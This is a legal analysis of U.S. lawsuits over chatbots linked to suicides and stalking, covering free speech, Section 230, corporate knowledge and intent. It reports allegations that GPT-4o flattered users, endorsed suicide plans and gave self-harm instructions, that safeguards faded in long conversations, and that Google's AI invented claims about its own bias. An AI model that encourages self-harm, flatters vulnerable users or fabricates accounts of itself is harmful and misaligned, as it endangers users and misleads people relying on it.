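A law clinic at the University of Colorado had filed a brief for three youth organisations, urging Judge Conway to let the case proceed. According to Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, the brief argued, among other things, that a language model generates text by statistical methods and without human intent. Center for Humane Technology's *What Would We Lose If Machines Had Legal "Speech"?* takes a similar view, drawing on an essay in which the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that the First Amendment exists to protect human expression.

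The clinic also compared free speech with copyright, which does not protect work that no human created. This comparison is weak because copyright rewards authors, while the First Amendment also protects readers. A plain list of names and telephone numbers has no copyright in the United States, but the government could not simply ban people from printing one.

The best argument for Judge Conway's decision to wait for evidence was that whether a human choice lies behind a reply depends on how the company trained and instructed the model, which a judge cannot know from the complaint alone. A fixed message that an employee wrote for users in crisis is obviously human expression, but a sentence the model composed in the voice of a *Game of Thrones* character may owe something to the developer, to the user, and to millions of pages of other people's writing, in proportions that nobody had investigated.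 Judge Conway noted that the influence of a user's chosen persona on the conversation was uncertain. Waiting was therefore reasonable, even if her use of Barrett's concurrence was not very convincing.

### Shaping the replies without speaking them

The families attribute a chatbot's replies to the company by arguing that the company shaped them, but they answer the free speech defence by arguing that nobody was speaking. Garcia makes both arguments in her filings. FIRE quotes her amended complaint as alleging that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control all C.AI characters", and that their own "words" injured Sewell. Law360 reported that, in opposing the motion to dismiss, she called the system a parrot and said that humans cannot even examine many of the mathematical functions behind its output, "let alone control them".

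Character Technologies wanted the replies protected without claiming to have made them. Goldman compares this to speaking in the passive voice, in that some unnamed person creates the content and the user has a right to it. He sees the appeal, because a company that admits to publishing a chatbot's words might be held liable for defamation. Calvert noted the same advantage before the ruling, writing that a focus on users would let the court avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators were speaking.

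The free speech groups are less cautious. CDT and EFF argue that developers express themselves when they select training data, tell human reviewers which replies to prefer, and write instructions for the model. FIRE adds that people already sue developers for defamation over chatbot output, and that defamation requires a statement, which is speech. But a developer that adopted these arguments would be telling the jury that its chatbot's replies to a suicidal teenager were partly the developer's own expression.

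CDT and EFF also see the user as an author, even when the user gives no explicit instructions. In their view, a person who describes his distress to a chatbot built to be comforting has implicitly directed it to comfort him. That may be true of comfort, but it is a stretch to say that Adam Raine directed ChatGPT to tell him he did not owe his parents survival when he typed that he did not want them to blame themselves.

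A developer can claim a chatbot's replies as protected speech without accepting blame for a death, just as a newspaper can defend an article as its own and still deny responsibility for what a reader did next. OpenAI takes roughly this position in the Florida State University cases, where it combines a free speech defence with its argument about factual information. A developer that disowns a reply, however, can hardly defend it as something it chose to express. If OpenAI says that a message approving of a suicide plan broke its rules and appeared only because the user had got round the safeguards, it would have to rely on the user's right to receive that message.

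The families can best resolve the difficulty in their own position by separating control over a risk, which matters for negligence, from the choice to express a message, which is the subject of Barrett's question. No court is known to have adopted this distinction for chatbots, and its application to these cases is inferred from the arguments on both sides. A dog's owner has to control the dog and may have to pay if it bites, but the bite does not express the owner's opinion. Similarly, OpenAI could have had enough control over GPT-4o to measure and reduce how often its replies approved of suicide plans, without any employee having wanted to tell users that suicide was a good idea.

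This answer works well for tendencies that nobody chose. If a model becomes sycophantic because users rated flattering replies highly, the developer may have been careless to release it, but it is hard to find a person who decided to express flattery. FIRE would say that selecting the training methods was itself expressive. That argument would cover almost any decision that affects text, including a decision to skip a safety test.

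Written rules pose a harder problem for the families. CDT and EFF cite OpenAI's Model Spec as an example of a document full of "editorial judgments" about what a model should and should not say. The Raines rely on an earlier version of it to attribute ChatGPT's replies to OpenAI. If they prove that OpenAI instructed the model to validate a user's feelings and keep the conversation going, and that the replies followed those instructions, they will have strong evidence of attribution. But the same proof would bring the case closer to Barrett's example of protected speech, in which software carries out a choice that people made about content. This trade-off is an inference from comparing the Raines' allegations with Barrett's concurrence, and no court has yet had to deal with it.

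The rules do not settle the matter, though, because not every instruction about words conveys an idea. The rule that CDT and EFF quote bars the model from giving detailed steps for dangerous activities such as making chemical weapons, which is at least as much a safety precaution as an opinion. An instruction never to quit a conversation could express a view about how to treat people in distress, or it could just be a way to keep the service running, like telling call-centre staff not to hang up. Internal documents about why OpenAI wrote it would help a court decide which.

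A reply that encouraged self-harm also broke other rules in the Model Spec, so it did not carry out that part of OpenAI's editorial policy. CDT and EFF answer that a speaker does not need perfect control over the final message. They cite *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), where the Supreme Court treated cable companies' selection of channels as protected. But a cable company chooses among programmes made by others. If a marcher in a parade unrolls a banner that the organisers had prohibited, few people would call it the organisers' message, though the organisers may still have been careless about who they let in.

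Users' right to listen could survive even if the developer expressed nothing. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* gives the example of a tenant who asks a chatbot about her legal rights and loses something if the developer blocks the answer for fear of lawsuits. The families can respond by asking for a narrow duty, such as a duty not to approve of a user's suicide plan. This would deprive other users of very little, whereas a duty to avoid every upsetting subject would deprive them of a great deal. CDT and EFF themselves accept that output could be speech and still sometimes give rise to liability, so a family could still win its case even if the court finds that the output is speech.

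### Section 230 and the other author

Section 230, which OpenAI has pleaded in *Raine*, covers only information that someone else provided. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. OpenAI would therefore have to show that ChatGPT's replies were entirely the work of others, such as the user or the people who wrote the training data.

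That argument conflicts with the claim that developers express themselves through a model's output. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended videos of a dangerous challenge, and the company raised a Section 230 defence. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech. It reasoned that *Moody* treats a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression. Other courts need not follow that decision, but the reasoning applies more strongly to a company whose system writes the text itself.

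Judge Conway did not analyze Section 230 in her *Garcia* order. She wrote that the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and the claim that Character.AI was not a product.

A developer that loses on Section 230 may also have to wait to appeal. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on 10 August, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeals from rulings denying it protection under the statute. That decision concerned social media, but it applies in federal trial courts in California, including the one hearing *Lyons*.

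## What the company knew, and how knowledge is proved

A family that gets past the arguments about products and speech must still prove its claim. Some claims require more proof of someone's state of mind than others.

| What the family must prove about the defendant's mind | Where the law requires it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Strict liability for a design defect |
| The defendant should have known of the danger | Negligence; failure to warn |
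| The defendant actually knew of someone else's wrongdoing | Aiding and abetting |
| The defendant acted with malice, which includes consciously disregarding people's safety | Punitive damages |

Suppose a rotten hotel balcony collapses under a guest. If an ordinary inspection would have found the rot, the hotel should have known about it. If the manager had read an engineer's report describing the rot, she actually knew about it. If she then rented out the room anyway because it was a busy weekend, a jury could find conscious disregard. Some criminal statutes that the families cite go further and require intent.

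Plaintiffs often allege that a company "knew or should have known" of a danger. If they can prove only that it should have known, they can still win a negligence claim, but they will not get punitive damages.

### Whose malice counts

Section 3294 of the California Civil Code allows punitive damages if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Malice means either an intent to injure or despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a drunk-driving case, the California Supreme Court explained that conscious disregard requires that the defendant was aware of the probable danger and deliberately failed to avoid it.

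An officer, director or managing agent of a corporate defendant must have acted with malice, or have authorised or ratified an employee's malicious act. *White v. Ultramar* (1999) defines managing agents as employees whose discretionary decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. The manager of eight convenience stores in that case qualified. At OpenAI, the head of a safety team might well qualify, but an engineer who adjusted one feature probably would not.

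GPT-4o's replies, however cruel, cannot establish malice by OpenAI, because malice has to be shown in a person who held office or set policy at the company. A family has to show that a senior person knew such replies were probable and went ahead anyway.

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) shows how a family might prove what a company knew. A 13-year-old boy was badly burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. A California appeals court upheld punitive damages under an earlier form of the corporate rule, citing evidence that Ford's senior managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and decided against paying for a fix. Although nobody at Ford had heard of the boy, it was enough that the managers knew about the danger to their customers.

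The families suing OpenAI allege that the company knew about a general risk, a policy choice, and one particular user. The evidence for each differs in kind and value.

### Knowledge of a general risk

In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, the Raines allege that in spring 2024 Altman learned that Google would unveil a new model on 14 May, and then moved GPT-4o's launch from later in the year to 13 May. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They quote an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, resigned within days of the launch.

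OpenAI defends its testing. The Raines rely partly on press reports, and even if every detail is right, they have better evidence that OpenAI rushed than that it knew about the risk of suicide. The team that complained of a "squeezed" schedule and Leike's team both worked mainly on catastrophic risks, rather than on what a chatbot might write to a depressed teenager.

More time for testing might not have revealed the danger. GPT-4o scored perfectly on OpenAI's single-prompt tests for self-harm instructions, and another month of those tests would presumably have produced the same result. The Raines' real objection is that OpenAI used the wrong test, which concerns what the company should have known.

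Timing is a further difficulty, because much of the evidence about OpenAI's knowledge dates from after Adam Raine's death in April 2025. In August the company published GPT-4o's lower score on longer conversations, and in October its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. In its August post about fading safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the problem. The Raines argue that it must have learned this either in testing before the launch or in the months afterward. That is probably true, but it doesn't help their case if OpenAI learned it in June 2025, after his death. They need dated internal documents showing that the company knew earlier.

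Two remarks by Altman are also weaker evidence than they look. On a podcast in July 2025, he said that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". The Raines treat this as an admission, but he was talking about legal confidentiality for those conversations. In September 2025 he estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and still died. He calculated this from the number of suicides worldwide, about 15,000 a week, and the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT, about a tenth, so the estimate is not evidence of what OpenAI's records contained.

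On the day Adam died, Altman told a TED audience that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". A bereaved parent may reasonably hear this as describing an experiment on the public. But it is weaker evidence of malice than of negligence, because someone who thinks the stakes are low is not aware of a probable danger.

The Raines allege that after May 2024, OpenAI's internal reports and test data showed a sharp rise in conversations involving mental health crises and self-harm. If senior people read those reports before April 2025 and left the model as it was, a jury could find conscious disregard, and the case could come close to *Grimshaw*. But the Raines make this allegation "on information and belief", which means they believe it but cannot yet prove it.

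### What the Model Spec changes prove

A written rule about suicidal users proves that someone at the company considered such users. The Raines rely on OpenAI's 2022 behaviour guidelines, the first Model Spec of 8 May 2024, and the revision of 12 February 2025. In several places, their description of these documents goes beyond what OpenAI wrote.

| What the Raines allege | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
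| Until May 2024, ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
| In May 2024, OpenAI told the model to stay in the conversation "no matter what" | Give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources when applicable, and do not change or quit the conversation |
| The May 2024 version stopped the model from asking what users intended | Do not ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse; on topics such as mental health, frame answers to reduce the risk of harm |
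| In February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its disallowed content | The category omits self-harm, but the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm" |
| From then on, the model merely had to "try" to prevent harm | Try to prevent imminent harm, and avoid advice that could lead to immediate physical harm |

The 2022 guidelines seem to be instructions for people writing example answers to train the model, because they tell "you" to take on a task and "the Assistant" to give a refusal. The Raines call the resulting refusals "hard stops", but such guidance makes a refusal more likely without guaranteeing one.

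The word "removed" is also doubtful for February 2025. The Raines do not quote an earlier Model Spec that listed self-harm as disallowed content, and they give conflicting dates for the end of the refusal rule. In one place, while arguing that OpenAI's rules contradicted each other, they allege that the May 2024 version still required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests.

OpenAI's wording supports a narrower but serious claim. In May 2024 people at OpenAI decided that the model should keep talking to users in mental distress, and in February 2025 they changed "should not" quit the conversation to the stronger "should never". OpenAI published both rules, so it can hardly deny knowing about them.

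One passage in the February revision may help the Raines more than the rule they emphasise. In it, OpenAI gave "providing self-harm instructions" as an example of how a model might cause harm by simply doing what a user asked. Two months before Adam died, then, people at the company had described in writing the kind of failure his parents allege. The Raines present the passage as an admission that the new approach was dangerous, but OpenAI can reply that it named the danger to guard against it.

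Either reading proves that OpenAI knew of the danger, but not that it disregarded it, because a company that writes a rule against a danger has given it at least some attention. The Raines' position would be much stronger if they could show that someone senior at OpenAI knew how often the rule failed in long conversations. Altman has described the Model Spec as showing "how we intend for the model to behave", which gives them a reason to ask what he knew about how the model's actual behavior differed from what was intended.

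The Raines also allege that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose steeply after the February revision, and that his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing suggests that the revision contributed, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more of those messages under the old rules too.

### From reckless indifference to intentional misconduct

When the Raines amended their complaint in October 2025, they changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The earlier theory was that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without caring enough about what it might do. The newer theory is that OpenAI removed a working safeguard to keep people talking. Jurors may more easily forgive a company that never thought of a safeguard than one that deliberately removed it.

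The amended complaint changed the story more than the legal claims. It has two strict liability claims, two negligence claims, a claim under California's unfair competition law, and wrongful death and survival claims. None of them requires proof that OpenAI intended anyone to die. Where the Raines plead malice under section 3294, they still use the words "conscious disregard". They allege that OpenAI changed the rules intentionally, but not that it intended a death.

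The wording suggests that the old rule was narrower than the Raines allege, which would weaken the new theory. The Raines also need evidence of why OpenAI changed the rule. They infer a commercial motive from the timing, since the May 2024 version appeared five days before GPT-4o. Drafts and internal messages would be far better evidence.

### Automated flags on Adam Raine's messages

The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. It gave 181 of them a confidence score above 50%, and 23 a score above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The Raines also allege that the system recognised injuries in photographs he uploaded. But it scored the last photograph he sent, on the night he died, at 0% for self-harm risk.

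The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems recorded all this in real time, and they may be right. But they filed before they had OpenAI's internal records, and their lawyers could have produced the scores after Adam's death by running his messages through OpenAI's Moderation API, which is available to outside developers. If so, the scores would show what OpenAI could have found out, not what its systems recorded at the time.

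Even if the system flagged Adam's messages as he sent them, OpenAI probably lacked what the law calls actual knowledge about him if no employee ever looked. Courts ordinarily treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew, but all of that knowledge was still held by people.

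Even if no one read a flag, it is good evidence of negligence, because a careful company arranges for someone to see such warnings. OpenAI might answer that it could not read everything. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million users a week in its October estimate would take 200,000 hours, or 5,000 people working full time. But it could have had people review only the most alarming accounts, and a system can interrupt a conversation automatically without anyone reading it.

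For punitive damages, the Raines would do better to ask who decided how to handle flagged messages. OpenAI had the system score messages for self-harm, but somebody chose not to have a high score trigger human review or a forced stop. If a senior person made that choice knowing what the scores showed about users in general, the family could satisfy section 3294 even though nobody at OpenAI had read Adam's messages. The privacy concern that kept OpenAI from calling the police is a weaker reason for not interrupting the chat.

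### A warning from a human being

*Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes the allegation of human notice that was missing from *Raine*. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe through GPT-4o that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. She also alleges that he used the model to write fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

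On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and the company upheld its decision the same day, "after carefully reviewing" the account. The next day it restored his access and told him it had made a mistake. He then emailed OpenAI's safety team frantic messages about his scientific papers and a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name.

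Doe wrote to the same team on 13 November. She identified him as her stalker, explained how he was using ChatGPT, and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied from its support address that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that the company was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more. His threats escalated over the next two months, and police arrested him in January 2026 on felony charges that included communicating bomb threats.

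Doe's first claim is negligent entrustment, which plaintiffs typically use against someone who lends a car to a driver he knows is drunk. She alleges that the decisions to restore the account and to leave it open after her report "were human decisions". Her attribution argument is simpler than the Raines' because she can win on this claim without showing how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, if she proves that the company had good reason to think this customer was dangerous and gave the product back to him.

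But her evidence has gaps. She has not seen the chat logs and relies mostly on emails that her former boyfriend copied to her. She infers that a person restored the account, partly from OpenAI's statement that its "team" was reviewing his appeal. She also alleges that the account under review contained a conversation called "Violence list expansion". Her evidence is a screenshot he sent her around 25 September, almost a month after the review, so it doesn't prove what a reviewer could have seen in August.

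The first name at the bottom of the November reply also does not prove that a person read her message. That matters less, because a company that invites abuse reports will find it hard to argue that it had no notice of one just because nobody opened it. This distinguishes abuse reports from automated flags, but the distinction may be of little use to families after a suicide, because often the only person who could have reported the danger was the one using the chatbot. Adam Raine's parents, for example, found his conversations only after he died, so they could not have warned anyone.

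### How *Garcia* reached Google and the founders

Megan Garcia wanted to prove knowledge for a different reason, to hold Google responsible for an app that another company ran. At the pleading stage, Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted two ways of holding Google responsible.

The first theory treated Google as the maker of a component. In Florida, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Neither ground requires proof of knowledge. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that Character.AI's model was "invented and initially built at Google". Judge Conway noted that building on similar technology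 that Google had made public would not have been enough. She thought the allegations went further, because Google had also supplied the specialised chips and cloud services without which, according to Garcia, the product would not have existed.

Garcia's other theory was that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies, which required her to show that Google had actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Google objected that aiding and abetting made no sense for a strict liability claim, since a manufacturer can be strictly liable without knowing of any defect. Judge Conway answered that even if the manufacturer was unaware of a defect, Garcia could still prove that Google knew.

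Garcia inferred Google's knowledge from the company's own research. She alleged that Google employees had studied the dangers of its language models, including the danger that users would "ascribe too much meaning to the text", and that Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. She also alleged that Character Technologies built its product on LaMDA. Judge Conway reasoned that these allegations described more than a failure to notice red flags and, if true, could support a plausible inference that Google knew the app was defective.

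The inference is generous. Judge Conway relied on *Perlman v. Wells Fargo* (2014), in which a bank's fraud investigator had examined the accounts a swindler was using for a Ponzi scheme. Google's researchers, by contrast, had studied an earlier model, before Character.AI existed. Knowing that people read too much into a chatbot's words is also different from knowing that a particular app, with its own training, characters and age rating, was defective. Google might have known much more by 2023, when it was supplying Character.AI with computing power, but Garcia would have had to prove that from later documents, and the case settled before she had to.

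Garcia conceded that the Florida court had no ordinary basis for jurisdiction over Shazeer and De Freitas, so she argued that Character Technologies was their alter ego, a company with no real existence apart from its owners. To accept this argument, Florida courts require that the owners did more than own and run the company. They must have dominated it, used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and injured the plaintiff by doing so.

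Garcia alleged that the founders wrote much of the model's code, formed the company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, and left behind "a shell of a company" when they returned to Google. Judge Conway thought these allegations "conceivably could support" the theory. She denied the founders' motions and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on jurisdiction, after which the founders could renew their motions. Shazeer's August 2025 declaration about the company's independence addresses the first part of the test, but no court ruled on it.

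Garcia's allegations about the founders also concern what they knew. If they left Google because it would not release LaMDA, they had probably heard Google's reasons for withholding it. That knowledge would help prove negligence or malice, but the alter-ego theory depends more on what they used the company for than on what they knew about chatbots.

### The claims against Sam Altman

Altman lives in California, so the Raines can sue him there without an alter-ego theory. They also do not need to prove that OpenAI is a sham to hold him personally liable. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), an intruder attacked a resident after the directors of her homeowners' association made her disconnect outdoor lights she had installed following a burglary. The California Supreme Court held that directors can be personally liable for their own negligence, even when they act for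 the organisation. The Raines therefore allege that Altman himself brought the launch forward, overruled the safety staff, and knew the testing was insufficient.

The Raines name Sam Altman in both the strict liability and the negligence claims, but not in the unfair competition claim. The negligence claim fits him better because courts usually impose strict liability on the business that makes or sells a product. The Raines also sue up to ten investors whom they have not publicly identified. They allege that these investors pressed OpenAI to launch early, knowing that it would have to cut testing short.

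Causation is the weak point of the claim against Altman. The Raines say OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024. Adam would therefore probably have been using it by April 2025 whichever date Altman chose. The Raines have to show that the lost months of testing would have produced a safer model, and that OpenAI's later updates would have kept it safer. Their best evidence of what Altman knew is the allegation that he overruled his own staff. Whether that amounts to conscious disregard depends on whether the staff only asked for more time or warned him that the model might encourage teenagers to kill themselves.

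Even if a court dismissed Altman as a defendant, the allegations about him could still matter, because he is an officer of OpenAI and malice on his part would count as the company's under section 3294. The Raines also quote his October 2025 announcement that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could relax its restrictions in most cases. The announcement is some evidence of his attitude six months after Adam died, but little evidence of what he knew before the death.

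### What defamation cases add

Courts have more experience looking for a state of mind behind a chatbot's output in defamation cases, which concern false statements that damage someone's reputation. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The term does not refer to spite. AEI explains that the test is subjective and depends on what the defendant actually believed when the statement was published.

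Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist the false information that a lawsuit accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT had "a proclivity to invent lies" and left it running. On 19 May 2025, Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. One of her reasons, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings, could not have taken the output as fact.

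She also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Walters had not shown even ordinary negligence, and so could not show actual malice. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI and so is not neutral, attributes the negligence finding to the company's efforts to reduce false output and to warn users about it. The reasoning is still a caution for the suicide cases, because a developer can know that its system sometimes fails badly and not be negligent if it took reasonable care over the problem.

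Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had more specific evidence against Google. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused on 24 July to dismiss his Delaware suit over 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including false claims that he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. She applied a rule that closely fits the chatbot cases. A plaintiff suing an institution must show that the people in it who were responsible for the publication had the required state of mind.

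Starbuck had been complaining since December 2023. He tagged Google's chief executive in posts on X, and a Google employee corresponded with him before resigning. In July and August 2025 he sent two letters to the company's legal department, both before the first of the 22 statements. Judge Adams thought the letters might have reached the people responsible for policing the AI's output, and that those people might have done nothing. She distinguished *Walters* because that case had no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the output would probably be false.

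She had not seen the letters but did not need to, because the Delaware test at this stage is only whether it is reasonably conceivable that the plaintiff could win. That is easier to meet than the federal test Judge Conway used. To win at trial, Starbuck must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

Starbuck alleges that Google's AI "admitted" to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and that it put the number of users who had received falsehoods about him at 2,843,917. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constant lying. Judge Adams replied in her opinion that she could not yet draw an inference against him on that basis. She thought it possible that the AI could review its own programming and had reported it accurately, and left the matter for discovery.

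Eugene Volokh, a law professor, had taken the opposite view on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). He did not think a model's statements could count as its developer's admissions, or even as evidence of the facts. His view is more persuasive. An employee's statement about her work can sometimes count against her employer because she was there and her job lets her know the facts. A language model asked about its own design will usually generate a plausible answer whether or not it has access to the facts, and a figure as exact as 2,843,917 is the kind of detail models invent. A real usage log would be evidence, but Starbuck would have to get it from Google.

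In *Raine*, ChatGPT's output on Adam's last night included the words "I know what you're asking", and his parents write that ChatGPT had "explicitly acknowledged understanding". ChatGPT's words are important evidence of how the product behaved and what Adam read, but they are not evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew what he was asking.

The defamation rulings suggest that a specific complaint, sent to people who could act on it, helps a plaintiff more than proof that a company knew its chatbot sometimes made errors. This applies only partly to the suicide cases, because actual malice concerns the truth of a particular statement, whereas conscious disregard under section 3294 concerns danger to people. Walters could not win by proving that OpenAI knew ChatGPT made things up and kept it running. A similar argument won punitive damages for the boy in the Pinto, and it might do so for the Raines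 if they can prove that somebody senior at OpenAI knew before April 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards fail in long conversations.

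## How claims that require intent are brought over a machine's output

Four of the suits filed in November 2025 accuse OpenAI of the crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, and *Shamblin* also alleges manslaughter. Stephanie Gray made both accusations in January 2026 over the death of her son Austin, according to Courthouse News Service's *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide*. She alleges that ChatGPT used *Goodnight Moon*, a book he had loved as a child, to argue for letting go of life, even though he had told it that he did not want to die.

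These are civil suits, so nobody goes to prison if the families win. In International Business Times UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide*, Laura Marquez-Garrett, who represents Zane Shamblin's parents, explained the accusation by saying that if ChatGPT had been human, "there would be a manslaughter investigation at the very least". These crimes are hard to apply to a chatbot because legislators wrote them for people. A person who sends a message normally supplies both the words and their purpose, but here a model supplied the words, and any purpose has to come from somewhere else.

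### Negligence per se, step by step

In an ordinary negligence case the jury works out for itself what a careful person would have done. Negligence per se lets the plaintiff use a statute as the answer. If the speed limit outside a school is 25 miles an hour and a driver hits a child at 40, the child's lawyer doesn't need to argue about what speed is safe. In California, section 669 of the Evidence Code requires four things:

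1. The defendant violated a statute or similar rule.
2. The violation caused the death or injury.
3. The harm came from the kind of event that the statute exists to prevent.
4. The victim was one of the people whom the statute exists to protect.

The jury must then presume the defendant was careless, unless the defendant proves that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. The plaintiff has to prove the violation only to the ordinary civil standard, and nobody needs to have been convicted of it.

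The families mostly rely on section 401(a) of the California Penal Code, which prohibits aiding or encouraging suicide. They can easily show that the law is meant to prevent suicides and protect people at risk of one. They also have to prove causation, which is disputed. The hardest requirement is showing that OpenAI committed the crime.

Using a deliberate crime to prove carelessness is odd. A family that can prove deliberate encouragement has already proved something much worse than negligence, so the presumption of negligence doesn't make its case easier to prove. The families probably benefit in other ways. Proving the crime would establish most of what they need for punitive damages, and "encouraged a suicide" is a more serious accusation to a jury than "failed to take reasonable care".

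Some plaintiffs do not plead negligence per se. The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* omits it, as does Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), although the same organisation had pleaded it for Amaurie Lacey's father. Alice Carrier died in Montreal, which may explain the omission in her case, because California's criminal law does not obviously cover a suicide in Canada. Michael Lines cites section 401(a), but only as part of a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs obtain refunds and court orders but not damages. If Lines won on that claim alone, he could recover his ChatGPT subscription fees but no compensation for his injuries.

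### What section 401(a) asks of a person

The section makes it a felony for any person to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another to commit suicide. The Penal Code defines "person" to include corporations, but the requirement that the person act deliberately makes the section difficult to apply to a company.

California's leading case is *In re Joseph G.* (1983), in which one of two teenagers survived a suicide pact. The state supreme court held that the survivor was guilty of aiding a suicide, not of murder. He had clearly meant both of them to die, and he had taken part in the attempt. In *McCollum v. CBS*, the Osbourne case, the appeals court rejected a claim based on the same statute because the singer had taken no intentional part in a particular person's suicide. The statute therefore seems to apply only to someone who is involved in a particular person's death and wants it to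 happen.

William Melchert-Dinkel is the closest human comparison to a chatbot, because he did everything by typing. A Minnesota nurse, he posed online as a suicidal young woman, looked for people in suicide chat rooms and urged them to kill themselves. Two of them did, Mark Drybrough in England and Nadia Kajouji in Canada. He told the police that he had done it for the thrill, so the prosecutors had little trouble proving intent.

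Minnesota's law covered anyone who intentionally "advises, encourages, or assists" a suicide. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the state's supreme court ruled that the bans on advising and encouraging violated the First Amendment. It upheld the ban on assisting, which can cover speech that directly enables a suicide, such as detailed instructions. After a new verdict and another appeal, Melchert-Dinkel's only remaining conviction was over Drybrough, to whom he had given instructions. He had also suggested a method to Kajouji, who did not use it.

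California's statute, like Minnesota's, prohibits advising or encouraging suicide as well as aiding it. Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging. California's courts don't have to follow that ruling, but if they did, the families would have to prove that ChatGPT's output aided a suicide. That would be easier for some families than for others. In *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, filed by Tech Justice Law, Amaurie's father alleges that ChatGPT gave his son explicit instructions and that his son followed them. Gray's published allegations are mostly about encouragement.

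Lines alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI* that "a human would face criminal prosecution for the same conduct." He is probably right. When he wrote that he wanted to "come home" to God, GPT-4o replied, "Then come." A friend who sent that to a man in his condition might well face charges, and a jury could infer from the words that the friend wanted him dead. That inference does not carry over to a language model, whose reply is poor evidence of what anyone at OpenAI wanted.

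### Connecting the words to a deliberate choice

Section 20 of the Penal Code requires a crime to combine an act with intent or criminal negligence. The replies that allegedly encouraged Zane Shamblin came on the last night of his life, but people at OpenAI had made their choices about GPT-4o months or years earlier, for all its users, and none of them is known to have heard of him. Families in these cases have to connect the chatbot's replies to intent or criminal negligence on the developer's part, and there are three main ways they might try.

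#### The chatbot as the company's instrument

Lines's complaint describes GPT-4o as "the instrument encouraging his suicide attempt". The law has long treated someone who acts through a device as having acted himself. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a Californian had rigged a gun in his garage to fire at anyone who opened the door. It wounded a teenage burglar, and the state supreme court upheld the man's conviction for assault with a deadly weapon, even though he was out when the gun fired and had never met the boy.

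Under *Ceballos*, OpenAI can't escape section 401(a) merely because it finished designing the model before Zane logged on. But Ceballos wanted his gun to shoot whoever came through the door. An owner's earlier purpose can still count when the device acts, but the device can't supply a purpose the owner never had. The theory would work well against someone who built a chatbot to talk people into suicide, but no family alleges that OpenAI did this.

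#### The chatbot as something like an employee

An employer has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, sometimes including deliberate acts it had forbidden. If a paid counsellor on a crisis line told a caller to kill himself, the charity running the line might be liable even if its training manual prohibited this. If a court treated ChatGPT like that counsellor, OpenAI's rules against encouraging self-harm would not protect the company, which makes this theory the most useful to the families.

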